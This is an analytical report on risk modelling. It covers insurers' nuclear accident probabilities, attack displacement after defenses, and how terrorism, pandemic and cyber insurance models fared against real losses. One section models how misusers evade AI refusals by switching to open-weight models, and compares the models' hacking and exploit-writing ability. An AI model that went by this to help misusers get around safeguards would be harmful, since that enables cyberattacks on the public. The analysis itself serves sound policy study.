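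Wood's paper, also from 1981, shows how to get such a figure from a premium. In 1973 Herbert Denenberg, a former insurance commissioner of Pennsylvania, noted that insurers charged $1,000 a year for each $1 million of cover above $40 million. Expenses took 42% of the premium, leaving $580 to pay claims. If insurers expected to break even, they put the yearly chance of a claim that large at 580 / 1,000,000, or about 1 in 1,700.

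The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island happened after about 500 reactor-years of operation and led to $25 million in damage claims. Insurers' premiums for cover at that level had implied that the chance of such a costly accident was about 1 in 1,060 per reactor-year, while the government's Reactor Safety Study had implied 1 in 33,000. Wood concluded that the insurers had underestimated the chance by a factor of two and the government by a factor of 66.

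The accident is good evidence against the government's figure, which implied only a 1.5% chance of such an accident in 500 reactor-years. The government study used event trees, so any accident sequence its analysts missed made the total too low. The accident is much weaker evidence for the insurers' figure, because a single event in 500 reactor-years is reasonably compatible with any rate from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year.

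It is also unclear whether insurers believed the probabilities that Denenberg and Wood calculated. Wood pointed out that the calculation assumes normal profits and no extra charge for taking a risk, although the insurers worked through joint pools that gave them ample opportunity to collude. The general manager of the pools had said that no company would tie up its money for less than $1,000 per $1 million of cover. The 1 in 1,700 may therefore reflect a minimum price more than the insurers' view of how likely an accident was. *Risk Assessment and Nuclear Insurance* (Deitchman and King, 1976), written by two insurance brokers, also reports that insurers lowered their rates and refunded a large part of premiums after years of safe operation. Unless Denenberg's 42% for expenses already included these refunds, the implied chance of an accident should be lower.

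Over the longer record, *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three to five core damage events in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, or between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 5,000 a year for each reactor. By that count, the insurers' 1 in 400 was about 5 to 12 times too high, and the government's 1 in 20,000 was 4 to 10 times too low. Reactors became safer after Three Mile Island, so 1 in 400 may have been closer for the plants of the 1970s. The insurers were right to be more cautious than the government, but the evidence doesn't show that they knew the rate, so "remarkably accurate" is still too strong.

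Their prices also give no information about the worst accidents. In 1973 insurers offered at most $95 million of cover, while the Reactor Safety Study estimated that an extreme accident could cause $14 billion in property damage alone. Wood noted that insurers might have refused to sell more because they thought such accidents likely, or only because they could not survive paying for one.

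## Attackers who switch targets or tools when one is protected

A new defense can reduce attacks on the target it protects but increase them elsewhere, because attackers may switch to another target, method, time or tool when their first choice becomes harder. This switch is called attack substitution, and the harm it causes elsewhere is called displaced harm. An analyst has to subtract displaced harm from the harm the defense prevents.

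Suppose an airport starts to search passengers, and a group planning a hijacking there doesn't go ahead. If the group kidnaps a diplomat instead, that is substitution, which criminologists call displacement. If it gives up on violence, the search has deterred it. If it carries out the same hijacking six months later, the search has only delayed it, though the police may find the group in the meantime. Searches can also protect airports that don't have them, because hijackers who don't know which airports search passengers may avoid those too. Criminologists call this a diffusion of benefit. *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, published by CREST, a British center for research on security threats, notes that few evaluations look for either displacement or diffusion.

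### Metal detectors and embassy walls

American airports introduced metal detectors in January 1973, and hijackings fell sharply. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), Enders and Sandler examined whether terrorists had switched to other types of attack. They used quarterly counts of each type of transnational attack from 1968 to 1988. Their main method, vector autoregression, predicts the number of attacks of each type from the numbers of all types in earlier quarters. It can therefore show whether one type tends to rise as another falls. They combined it with intervention analysis, which estimates how much each count shifted when a policy began, to test six policies.

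After the metal detectors were installed, hijackings and incidents involving diplomats became less common, but there were more kidnappings, assassinations and "barricade missions", in which attackers seize a building and hold the people inside. When the United States fortified its embassies, attacks on them fell but assassinations of diplomatic officials rose. *UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism* (Sandler, Enders and Cauley, 1990) had also found more hostage-taking after the metal detectors, and no discernible effect from international agreements. It shares two authors with the 1993 study, so it is not independent confirmation.

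*Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, a University of Alabama article about Enders's work, describes the switch from hijackings to kidnappings and other hostage-taking as roughly one for one. Even so, the total harm may have changed a great deal. If 10 hijackings with 100 hostages each gave way to 10 kidnappings of one person each, the number of hostages would fall from 1,000 to 10. Harm could instead rise when attackers switch from embassies to assassinations, because a successful assassination always kills someone, while an attack on an embassy may not.

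The study also had no comparison group. Kidnappings might have increased after 1973 because of new groups that had never considered hijacking a plane, and counts of attacks can't show whether the same people switched.

*Testing a rational choice model*, a later study of airline hijackings, separated hijackers by motive. Using survival analysis, which estimates how the chance of another attempt changes over time, it found that attempts became less likely after airports introduced metal detectors and put police at checkpoints. But the policies it tested significantly reduced only hijackings unrelated to terrorism. Many of those hijackers wanted a flight to Cuba, so other kinds of attack were no substitute. This result fits poorly with the substitution argument, because terrorists who were still hijacking planes had less reason to switch to other attacks. However, there may have been too few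 terrorist hijackings to detect a fall.

Public Safety Canada summarized a systematic review that found almost no high-quality evaluations of counterterrorism measures. The review concluded that metal detectors reduce hijackings, but said only that they "may" displace attacks. That caution seems right, because the fall in hijackings is well supported, while the switch to other attacks is plausible but much less certain.

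### How much crime moves elsewhere

Criminologists have more cases to study than terrorism researchers do. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks and lighting. There were signs of displacement, where offenders switch to other places, targets or methods, in 26% of 574 observations. There were signs of diffusion, where crime also falls beyond what was protected, in 27%. When displacement occurred, it was usually smaller than the reduction in crime at the protected place.

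The 26% is the share of observations with any sign of displacement, large or small, not the share of prevented crime that moved. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* says that reviewers recorded evidence "consistent with" displacement, and recommends treating the figures as a general guide. To measure displaced harm, an evaluator needs counts from both the protected place and the places where crime may have moved. If new lighting cuts thefts in a car park from 100 to 60 while thefts in nearby streets rise from 50 to 60, it has prevented 40 thefts in the car park and displaced 10, for a net reduction of 30.

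Evaluators usually look for displaced crime nearby, so they would miss a thief who moved to another city. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* partly addresses this by reviewing 43 quasi-experiments in medium-sized and large areas, and also finds displacement uncommon. Both reviews are good evidence that crime doesn't always move, but weaker evidence about terrorists, who may be more determined than car thieves.

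### When police close online attack services

A booter is a website that customers pay to flood another site with traffic until it stops working. In December 2018 the FBI seized the domains of 15 booters. According to *DDoS hide and seek* (2020), published by APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, one booter had already registered a spare domain, which was among the world's million most popular sites three days after the seizure. The seizures reduced the traffic that booters sent to the machines they use to amplify attacks, but did not significantly change the traffic reaching victims.

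Police in several countries began a much larger operation in December 2022. Vu, Collier and colleagues (2025) studied it in *Assessing the Aftermath*, using millions of attack records, visits to the seized sites and conversations on underground forums. More than half of the sites that police seized in the first wave returned, after a median of one day, but their new domains had 80–90% fewer visitors. Attacks worldwide fell by 20–40% for six weeks at most, and a second wave of seizures had little effect.

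The sellers therefore switched domains more easily than their customers followed them. A 30% fall lasting six weeks removes only about 3.5% of a year's attacks, a small reduction for an international police operation. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025) argues that the operation would still be worthwhile if it drove away teenagers and gamers and left only committed criminals. If those criminals do most of the damage, however, the number of users would fall more than the harm.

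### What makes switching likely

Enders and Sandler expected terrorists to behave somewhat like businesses, moving to a similar type of attack when the first starts to take more money or effort. On this view, attackers are most likely to switch when the alternative offers a similar payoff, takes little more money or effort, and needs skills they already have. For example, kidnapping suits a group that wants hostages to bargain with, and a booter's customer needs no skill to try another booter. Adversarial risk analysis can turn such judgments into a probability of switching, as in the two-target example.

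Attackers can avoid some defenses more easily than others by switching targets or tools. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) distinguishes defensive measures, which make an attack more expensive or less likely to succeed, from offensive ones, which aim to capture or kill terrorists or destroy their resources. A metal detector affects only one kind of attack, while an arrest makes it harder for a group to carry out any kind. Most AI safeguards are narrow defensive measures, like metal detectors, because each developer controls only its own models.

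### What remains after an AI model refuses

Suppose an AI system refuses to help someone plan a cyberattack. That person may give up, try another company's system, download an open-weight model or work without AI. A simple formula gives the effect on total harm:

net reduction = b × (1 − s × e)

Here *b* is the share of misuse that the safeguard blocks, *s* is the share of blocked users who switch, and *e* is their substitute's effectiveness relative to the original system. Suppose misuse would have caused 100 units of harm and the safeguard blocks 90% of it. If half of the blocked users switch to something 80% as effective, they still cause 90 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 36 units. The safeguard therefore reduces harm by 90 − 36 = 54 units, or 54%.

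| Case | b | s | e | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 54% |
| Safeguard blocks everything | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 60% |
| Substitute is much weaker | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 81% |
| Most blocked users switch | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 25% |
| Most switch to something better | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.2 | −7% |

In the starting example, a perfect safeguard would add only six percentage points, while a weaker substitute would add 27. A developer in this position gains little from improving its own filter if its competitors' models remain easy to misuse. The last row is possible because a substitute can work better for a criminal if it runs on a private computer, where no company can notice the misuse and close the account.

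The formula assumes that every misuse does the same harm on average. If the 10% of misuse that gets past the safeguard comes from skilled users who cause half of the harm, the safeguard blocks only 50% of the harm, and the net reduction is 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. The formula also assumes that those who switch are no more dangerous than those who give up. If the half who switch would have caused 80% of the blocked harm, the reduction falls to 0.9 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.8), or about 32%.

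An analyst can account for several substitutes by adding up their *s* × *e* values. Suppose 10% of blocked users go to another company's system that is 90% as effective, 30% go to an open-weight model that is 80% as effective, and 20% work without AI at 20% effectiveness. The sum is 0.09 + 0.24 + 0.04 = 0.37, and the net reduction is about 57%. The formula leaves out people whom the safeguard deters from trying at all, which would make it too pessimistic.

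No one appears to have published a measurement of *s* for AI. A company can see that a blocked user has stopped using its system, but not whether that person gave up or went elsewhere. Any value of *s* from 0.2 to 0.9 seems defensible. If *b* is 0.9 and *e* is 0.8, the net reduction falls from 76% to 25% across that range.

The existing evidence is about whether attackers can switch, not how many have. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) points out that users can adapt open-weight models to specific tasks. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that privately run AI agents could help criminals with many parts of their work, such as managing several break-ins at once. These are good reasons to expect some switching, especially by organized criminals, but the booter studies suggest that many casual users won't bother.

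### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models are one substitute for protected closed models, and their quality has been measured fairly well. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes each leading open-weight model's score on a general index and counts the days since the first closed model to reach that score became publicly available. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears.

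Raschka's figures don't count models that companies keep to themselves. This makes little difference for misuse by outsiders, because they can't use those models.

The gap between open-weight and closed models was wider in cybersecurity, according to Barry's October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The top open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). That put it between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the best closed models had by then reached 171. Some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

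The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a smaller gap in July, using GLM-5.2, an older model from Z.ai. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short tasks and on longer simulated attacks, one of which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and from about seven months earlier on that simulation. In 2025 the gap had mostly been 6 to 10 months. A full run of the simulation cost about $85 with the closed models and $46 with GLM-5.2, so cost is unlikely to discourage anyone from switching.

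CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, likewise found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of a closed model released in February 2026. The four-month figure is more credible for short tasks because two governments' tests agree. AISI considers its simulations weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and they contain no defenders who respond to the attack.

These lags don't give the value of *e*, which depends on the task. A model from six months ago may write a fraudulent e-mail as well as the newest one, so *e* would be close to 1. For the hardest tasks, *e* may be close to zero. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports a joint test by the British and American institutes in which Kimi K3, released in July, never managed the most serious kind of attack on any of 41 tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, managed it on an average of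 20. A model that is only a few months behind on a general index can therefore be very far behind on one dangerous task.

Developers can also widen that difference on purpose. Before Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, it reduced the model's ability to write working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A hacker may therefore find the model that leads Raschka's ranking a poor substitute.

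### What defenders gain from a temporary lead

If open-weight models keep catching up, *e* rises with time, and a safeguard that cuts harm by 81% today may cut it by 54% in six months. Restricting a model then mainly delays harm, and how much the delay helps depends on what defenders do in the meantime.

Anthropic tried this with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on April 7, 2026 but withheld from commercial release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). It gave selected organizations access through a program called Project Glasswing so that they could find flaws in their software before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the program's members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

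The lead lasted a little under five months. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 but delayed the public release of the weights by two weeks while selected security partners used the model under controlled conditions, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano and colleagues consider it comparable to Mythos Preview at building exploits, though it was still slightly behind on Epoch's index, at 160 against 165.

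Such a lead prevents less harm if users are slow to install updates. Suppose, as an invented example, that a set of widely used programs has 1,000 serious flaws, and defenders with a restricted model find and fix 15% of the remaining flaws each month. If attackers obtain a similar model after five months, about 444 flaws are left for them to exploit. But if each fix takes two months to reach users, only the fixes from the first three months will have been installed by then, and attackers can still exploit about 614 flaws.

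Publishing a fix can also help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could use Mozilla's published fixes to attack six recent releases of Firefox before users had received the updates. The number of fixes that users had installed by late August is therefore a better measure of the head start's benefit than the count of 10,000 vulnerabilities.

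Critics doubt that restricting one model achieves much. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argued in June that such abilities could no longer be kept from malicious users, so organizations should strengthen their systems. This is a good argument against relying on a restriction permanently, but it is less persuasive against a temporary restriction, which gives organizations some of the time they need to strengthen their systems.

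Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, went further in October. He argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had been open-weight from the start, because little seemed to have changed in the month after GLM-5.3's release. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures followed, which some called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he largely stands by his view but admits to being nervous about it.

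The disclosures don't settle the question, because defenders who find more flaws also disclose more. The quiet month doesn't settle it either, because defenders had spent almost five months looking for flaws with Mythos Preview by the time GLM-5.3 came out, while attackers in April would have faced software that nobody had checked in this way. A better test would be to compare later attacks on the software that Glasswing members checked with later attacks on similar software that they didn't check. This would still overstate the benefit of checking if attackers had switched to the unchecked programs.

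## How terrorism, pandemic and cyber models compare with actual losses

Insurers have used models of terrorism, pandemics and cyberattacks long enough to compare some of the estimates with real events. These comparisons can test whether a model included the kind of event that happened, whether it estimated the loss well once the event had happened, and whether it had the frequency right, which is by far the hardest of the three to check.

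### What 20 quiet years can show

Suppose a model gives a loss a return period of 250 years, which is a yearly chance of 0.4%. If the model is right, the chance of 20 years without the loss is 0.996^20, or 92%. If the true yearly chance is five times as high, at 2%, the chance of 20 years without the loss is 0.98^20, or 67%.

Twenty quiet years are therefore only about 1.4 times as likely at the lower rate as at the higher one. An insurer that initially thought the two rates equally likely should afterward be 58% confident in the lower one, which gives it little reason to change its prices. The odds in favor of the lower rate would reach 20 to 1 only after about 185 quiet years.

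A loss that does happen is stronger evidence. Exactly one such loss in 20 years is about 3.7 times as likely at the higher rate. But even if the model is correct, a 1-in-250-year loss has an 8% chance of happening at least once in 20 years. An insurer that relied on a dozen correct, unrelated models should expect about one of them to look wrong over that period.

Modelers of natural disasters can partly avoid this problem by combining regions. If a model estimates that each of 50 independent regions will have a loss of a certain size once every 250 years on average, it predicts about four such losses across all the regions in 20 years. If the true rate is five times higher, there will be about 20 in that time. A count of 10 or more would be good evidence against the model, and a lower count would be good evidence against the higher rate, with less than a 1% chance of error either way. Pandemics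 and malware cross borders, so for these risks the world is closer to one region than to 50 independent ones.

AIR's same-day estimate for Hurricane Andrew was only 16% below the eventual insured loss, which makes the storm a benchmark for estimates made just after an event. The storm passed quickly and homeowners' policies clearly covered wind damage. AIR already knew the wind and the buildings, so it mainly had to estimate the damage.

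Even for natural disasters, yearly totals are only a loose test of a model. Verisk's *AIR Worldwide Provides Annual Global View of Risk* put the average insured loss worldwide at nearly $100 billion a year in 2020, with a 1% chance of a year's losses exceeding about $301 billion. Natural catastrophes cost insurers $76 billion that year, according to Swiss Re figures in Intelligent Insurer's *2020 global insured catastrophe losses reach $83bn* (2020). The totals were $144 billion in 2017 and $139 billion in 2011, two of the worst years of the preceding decade. These totals fit the model, but they would also fit a model with an average of $80 billion or $120 billion.

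By 2026 the modeled average had risen to $171 billion. Verisk's *2026 Global Modeled Catastrophe Losses Report* (2026) describes a below-average year as "a favorable draw, not a change in the risk landscape". This may well be right, because a few years with very large losses pull up the average, so most years fall below it. But a company whose average was too high could give the same explanation after every quiet year.

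### American terrorism losses since 2002

The easiest terrorism forecast to check is for a fairly small loss. WCIRB (2018), California's rating bureau for workers' compensation insurance, reported that RMS's model gave a 9.5% chance of losses above $180 million, the amount that would trigger the federal terrorism program under its 2019 terms. The Treasury has never certified an attack under the program, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026).

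If the annual chance of a trigger was 9.5% from 2019 to 2025, the chance of seven years without one was 50%. Over all 23 years from 2003 to 2025, the same rate gives a 10% chance of no trigger, which starts to suggest that the rate was too high. But RMS did not make this forecast in 2003, and its rates have changed since. The comparison is also inexact because the model estimates losses, while the federal record shows certifications. An attack that cost $200 million would have passed the modeled threshold even if the Treasury had declined to certify it.

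Forecasts of larger losses are harder to test. RMS's comparison of terrorism with severe winter storms began at a return period of 100 years, and a 1-in-100-year loss has a 79% chance of not happening in 23 years.

Premiums and claims from 23 years can't establish whether terrorism insurance was fairly priced. The Treasury estimates that insurers collected $73.2 billion in terrorism premiums from 2003 to 2025, and the risk never led to a federal payment in that time. September 11 cost insurers about $60 billion in current dollars, so one repeat would have used up most of the premiums. They averaged $3.2 billion a year, roughly the expected annual cost of such an attack if it had a 5% chance each year. At that rate, there would still be a 31% chance of going 23 years without one. This calculation ignores insurers' expenses, smaller attacks and the government's share of a large loss.

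Modelers have also changed their estimates too often for any one version to build up a long record. In 2004 the insurance data company ISO used AIR's model to revise the expected losses that insurers use to price terrorism coverage, and filed for increases in most states, according to Claims Journal. Claims Journal's *RMS Model Reports Increased Risk of Extreme U.S. Terrorism Losses* (2005) then reported RMS's warning of a growing risk of extreme losses over the next five years. No certified attack followed. Around 2011 AIR made attacks in its American model rarer and less severe, citing al-Qaeda's reduced ability to mount large, coordinated operations (Claims Journal's *AIR Worldwide Updates Terrorism Model for the U.S.*). RMS's *Managing the Changing Landscape of Terrorism Risk* (2014) announced lower rates of large attacks for Britain, Canada and three other countries. AIR Worldwide (2016)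 then raised its American rates again.

These changes may all have been sensible, because the threat did change, but each forecast expired before anyone could check it.

The models' coverage of attack types is easier to judge. In 2005 AIR modeled bombs, aircraft crashes, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Andrew Coburn, then RMS's director of terrorism research, said that year that terrorists were turning to smaller attacks on poorly protected targets. AIR's 2016 model still left out shootings, even though gunmen had by then killed many people in Paris, San Bernardino and Orlando.

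The omission made little difference to property insurers. It mattered more to insurers that cover lost business or workers' injuries and deaths, because a workplace shooting can cause all three while leaving the building intact.

### What insurers expected from a pandemic

Before 2020, insurers mostly modeled pandemics as a threat to life and health insurance. A Swiss Re model described in ThinkAdvisor's *Influenza Pandemics* (2008) simulated many thousands of outbreaks based on the three influenza pandemics of the 20th century. In most developed countries, its 1-in-200-year pandemic would kill an extra 1 to 1.5 of every 1,000 people with life insurance. An insurer with a million policies of $100,000 each would owe an extra $100 million to $150 million in claims.

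European capital rules use a similar figure, a 0.15 percentage point rise in mortality, according to Chen's *An Enhanced Internal Model for Pandemic Risk* (2025). The Bank for International Settlements' *Vaccinating Insurers Against Pandemics* (2021) found that capital rules that dealt with pandemics at all did so mainly by accounting for deaths.

AIR's first pandemic model, aimed at life, health and disability insurers, covered only influenza, with more than 18,000 simulated events (Insurance Journal's *AIR Model Estimates Pandemic Flu Losses* (2013)). By July 2016, more than three years before COVID-19, the model also covered coronaviruses such as those that cause SARS and MERS (Insurance Journal, 2016). But insurers had mostly left out the cost of governments closing businesses and banning events.

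In *Covid-19*, Richter and Wilson (2020) compared the pandemic with the scenarios that many insurers had run each year. The milder scenario was usually the 2002 SARS epidemic and the extreme one was the 1918 influenza pandemic. Insurers expected to lose far more on their investments than on claims. They thought life insurance claims would be manageable because most of the people who died would have little or no life insurance. They also expected property and casualty claims (those outside life and health insurance) to be small because most policies excluded pandemics or required physical damage.

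The first two expectations held up well. Analysts estimated that market movements in early 2020 cut European insurers' solvency ratios, which compare their capital with the amount regulators require, by 16 to 25 percentage points. The industry still held far more capital than regulators required. Deaths had only a modest effect on insurers' finances, according to a paper by BIS staff that Investment Executive reported in 2021.

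The unexpected losses came in property and casualty insurance, where some business interruption policies covered closures caused by infectious disease. Insurers may have pictured a restaurant closing because a cook was ill, but governments closed nearly all restaurants at once. In Germany, many policies referred to a list of diseases in the infection law, and the government added the coronavirus to that list at the end of January 2020. Policyholders could argue that the policies covered diseases added to the list later, while insurers said they covered only the diseases listed in the contract.

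According to Richter and Wilson, event insurers assumed only a few large cancellations in most of their worst-case estimates, because a storm in London, for example, wouldn't stop a concert in Tokyo. But in Allianz's *Covid-19 losses settle, but pandemic effects linger*, a claims manager said the pandemic triggered essentially every film, production and live event policy in the world in 2020.

Richter and Wilson's comparison shows convincingly which lines of insurance surprised the industry. It is weaker evidence of how accurate the scenarios were, because they described typical practice after the pandemic had begun and did not score forecasts that particular insurers had made beforehand.

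### Estimating COVID-19's cost while it was happening

Analysts also disagreed about the cost once the pandemic was under way. Richter and Wilson collected early ranges from the research firm Autonomous and the broker Willis Towers Watson. Milliman's *Themes emerging from Q1 2020 earnings releases for non-life insurance companies* (2020) reported another range from the analysts Dowling Partners. The insurance market Lloyd's published the highest central estimate in *COVID-19 will see historic losses across the global insurance industry* (2020). Later figures came from the rating agency AM Best, as reported by Meckbach (2021), and from the broker Howden, in Claims Journal's *COVID-19 Loss of $44B Is 3rd Largest Catastrophe Cost to Insurers* (2022).

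| Date | Estimate by | Insured loss |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Autonomous | $31–86 billion |
| 2020 | Willis Towers Watson (US and UK only) | $32–80 billion, with extremes of $11 billion and $140 billion |
| May 2020 | Lloyd's | $107 billion |
| By June 2020 | Dowling Partners | $40–80 billion |
| August 2021 | AM Best | About $40 billion |
| January 2022 | Howden | $44 billion |

Lloyd's figure of $107 billion was 2.4 times Howden's $44 billion, a much larger error than AIR's for Andrew. Lloyd's also expected another $96 billion of investment losses. The ranges from Autonomous and Dowling included $44 billion, but the top of each range was two or three times the bottom, which leaves an insurer with a lot of uncertainty. Howden's total is not final, since AM Best warned that claims could take many years to settle.

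Much of the uncertainty was legal and could not be resolved by modelling the virus. Dowling assumed that courts and governments would not override policy wording, although legislators in eight American states had introduced bills to make insurers pay despite exclusions.

David Flandro of Howden argued more simply that the highest estimates were wrong because insurers had sold a limited amount of cover for canceled events and closures, and a loss of around $40 billion nearly exhausted it. Before the pandemic, insurers could have calculated a ceiling on event losses by adding up the maximum payment on every event policy, without knowing how a disease spreads. That ceiling would have been far above the estimates that assumed a few cancellations, and much closer to the actual loss.

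Lloyd's expected its members to pay between $3 billion and $4.3 billion in COVID-19 claims, with 31% for event cancellation, 29% for property cover and 11% for credit insurance. Howden's industry-wide figure of $44 billion is about half the $87 billion that Swiss Re gives for Hurricane Katrina in Insurance Journal's *Global Natural and Manmade Disasters Cost Insurers US$83B in 2020* (2020). Howden still ranked COVID-19 as the third-costliest catastrophe for insurers. Unusually, it struck lines of insurance and countries that insurers had expected to offset one another.

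### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

The World Bank published an unusually clear pandemic forecast when it sold catastrophe bonds in June 2017. Investors in such bonds receive high interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. These bonds and similar contracts called swaps could provide up to $425 million for outbreaks in the world's poorest countries. AIR was the only modeler, according to World Bank (2017). Artemis' *IBRD CAR 111-112*, an entry in a directory of catastrophe bonds, lists the modeled probabilities.

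| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Diseases | Influenza, coronaviruses | Coronaviruses, Ebola and related viruses, Lassa fever and two others |
| Bonds and swaps | $275 million | $150 million |
| Modeled chance of a payout | 4.92% | 9.44% |
| Modeled expected loss | 3.57% | 7.74% |
| Largest payout for a coronavirus | 16.67% | 100% |
| Payout for COVID-19 | $45.84 million | $150 million |

The probabilities appear to be yearly, as is usual for such bonds. If so, Class B had a 26% chance of paying at least once in its three-year term, and the payout in 2020 was not very surprising. The payout also did little to confirm the model, since its chance would have been 6% if the true yearly rate was 2%, and 49% if it was 20%.

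The same figures imply an expected payout of about $64 million over three years. Donor governments paid $107.2 million in premiums, about 1.7 times as much, because investors want a reward for taking the risk. The bonds and swaps then paid $195.84 million. That was more than the donors had paid, but by the model's estimates it was luck, and it doesn't show that the price was low.

The bonds never paid for Ebola, even though an epidemic in the Democratic Republic of Congo had killed enough people by December 2018 for a 30% payout from Class B. By June 2019 it had killed almost 1,400 and reached Uganda. But Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank's Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn't Function as Hoped* (2020) explains that the contract required at least 20 deaths in each of two countries. Cases also had to be growing at a rate set by a formula. A separate cash fund gave $61.4 million for this outbreak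 and an earlier one.

For a coronavirus, the conditions included at least 250 deaths in the countries that borrow from the World Bank, at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries, and at least 12 weeks since the start of the outbreak. The delay alone made the bonds a poor source of early money, because an outbreak that doubles every week grows about 4,000-fold in 12 weeks.

COVID-19 had met most of the conditions for a payout by March 23, 2020. On April 9, AIR reported that cases were not growing fast enough in the countries that counted toward the growth condition. Artemis suggests that the slowdown in China may have hidden the growth elsewhere. A week later, AIR reported that the growth condition had been met on March 31. The World Bank allocated the money to 64 countries on April 27, almost seven weeks after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, and finished transferring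 it by September 30.

Critics thought this was far too slow. The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) says the poorest countries had only 0.62% of the world's reported cases when the bonds paid, so the money was not late by those countries' own case counts. Both points are fair, but reported cases are a doubtful measure of need in countries with little testing. The World Bank did not renew the scheme when the bonds matured in July 2020.

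### NotPetya and the wrong policies

Cyber insurers were similarly surprised in June 2017, when NotPetya, a destructive program that many experts regarded as an attack on Ukraine, spread to companies around the world. Property Claim Services (PCS), the Verisk unit that compiles insurers' losses, tracked the cost for years afterwards.

PCS's figures for one victim, the drugmaker Merck, show where the early estimates went wrong. Later in 2017 PCS put Merck's insured loss at $275 million, according to Artemis' *PCS puts Merck malware cyber loss estimate at $275m*. Reinsurance News reported that PCS had raised this to $2 billion by the time the industry total reached $3 billion. Policies that expressly covered cyberattacks accounted for $250 million of Merck's loss, and policies that neither included nor excluded them accounted for the other $1.75 billion. The first estimate was therefore about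 a seventh of the later total, but only 10% above the later figure for express cyber cover, which PCS's new service had been set up to count.

The later figure is also an estimate, not a record of what insurers finally paid. Merck's property insurers argued that NotPetya was an act of war, which their policies excluded. New Jersey courts ruled for Merck, and the two sides later settled a $1.4 billion claim, according to Security Affairs' *Merck settles with insurers regarding a $1.4 billion claim over NotPetya damages*.

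Verisk's *Could NotPetya's Tail Be Growing?* (July 2019) reports that about 85% of the insured loss from NotPetya came from property policies that didn't mention cyberattacks. Insurers had mostly worried about lawsuits against companies and their directors. Two years after the attack, FedEx shareholders filed such a lawsuit over the damage to a subsidiary, and Verisk thought it could raise the insured total by more than 30%.

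The economic loss from a cyber event is a poor guide to the insured loss. Verisk lists 12 cyber events between 1999 and 2017 that cost at least $500 million each, including two computer worms that it puts at $37 billion and $38 billion. Only WannaCry and NotPetya led directly to meaningful insured losses. WannaCry, a ransomware attack in May 2017, caused about $4 billion in economic losses, of which only $50–60 million (roughly 1.4%) was insured. NotPetya caused $10 billion in economic losses, of which more than $3 billion (about 30%) was insured.

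The difference came largely from which companies were hit. Two companies accounted for more than 80% of NotPetya's insured loss, which would have been under about $600 million without them. A modeler who had perfectly predicted NotPetya's spread and total damage could still have misjudged the insured loss by a factor of five by assigning those two companies' infections to two others.

### The CrowdStrike outage

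On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed millions of Windows computers. According to Guy Carpenter's *Unveiling the Global Impact of CrowdStrike Event* (2024), some cyber catastrophe models contained only deliberate attacks, so they left out accidents like this one. Other models included accidental outages, but none that matched the CrowdStrike event.

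Guy Carpenter therefore took the most similar scenarios in the models, changed the affected software and the length of the outage, and removed costs that arise mainly from attacks, such as ransom payments and data recovery. The estimates that followed were all made after the event.

| Estimate by | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| PCS | At least $250 million | Cyber policies, including those combined with other cover |
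| Guy Carpenter | $300 million–$1 billion | Insured loss, mainly from interrupted business |
| CyberCube | $400 million–$1.5 billion | Separate cyber policies, plus CrowdStrike's own insurance |
| Parametrix | $540 million–$1.08 billion | Insured loss |
| Guidewire Cyence | $1–3 billion | Economic loss, insured or not |

Carrier Management (2024) reported the PCS figure, and Insurance Journal's *Guy Carpenter* (2024) reported the one from Parametrix, a company that models outages. According to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*, Parametrix calculated its insured range as 10% to 20% of a $5.4 billion economic loss at Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft. That loss is almost twice the top of Cyence's range, though it covers fewer than 500 companies. Unless the two firms define the loss very differently, they disagree about the damage, even though the modelers' insured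 ranges overlap.

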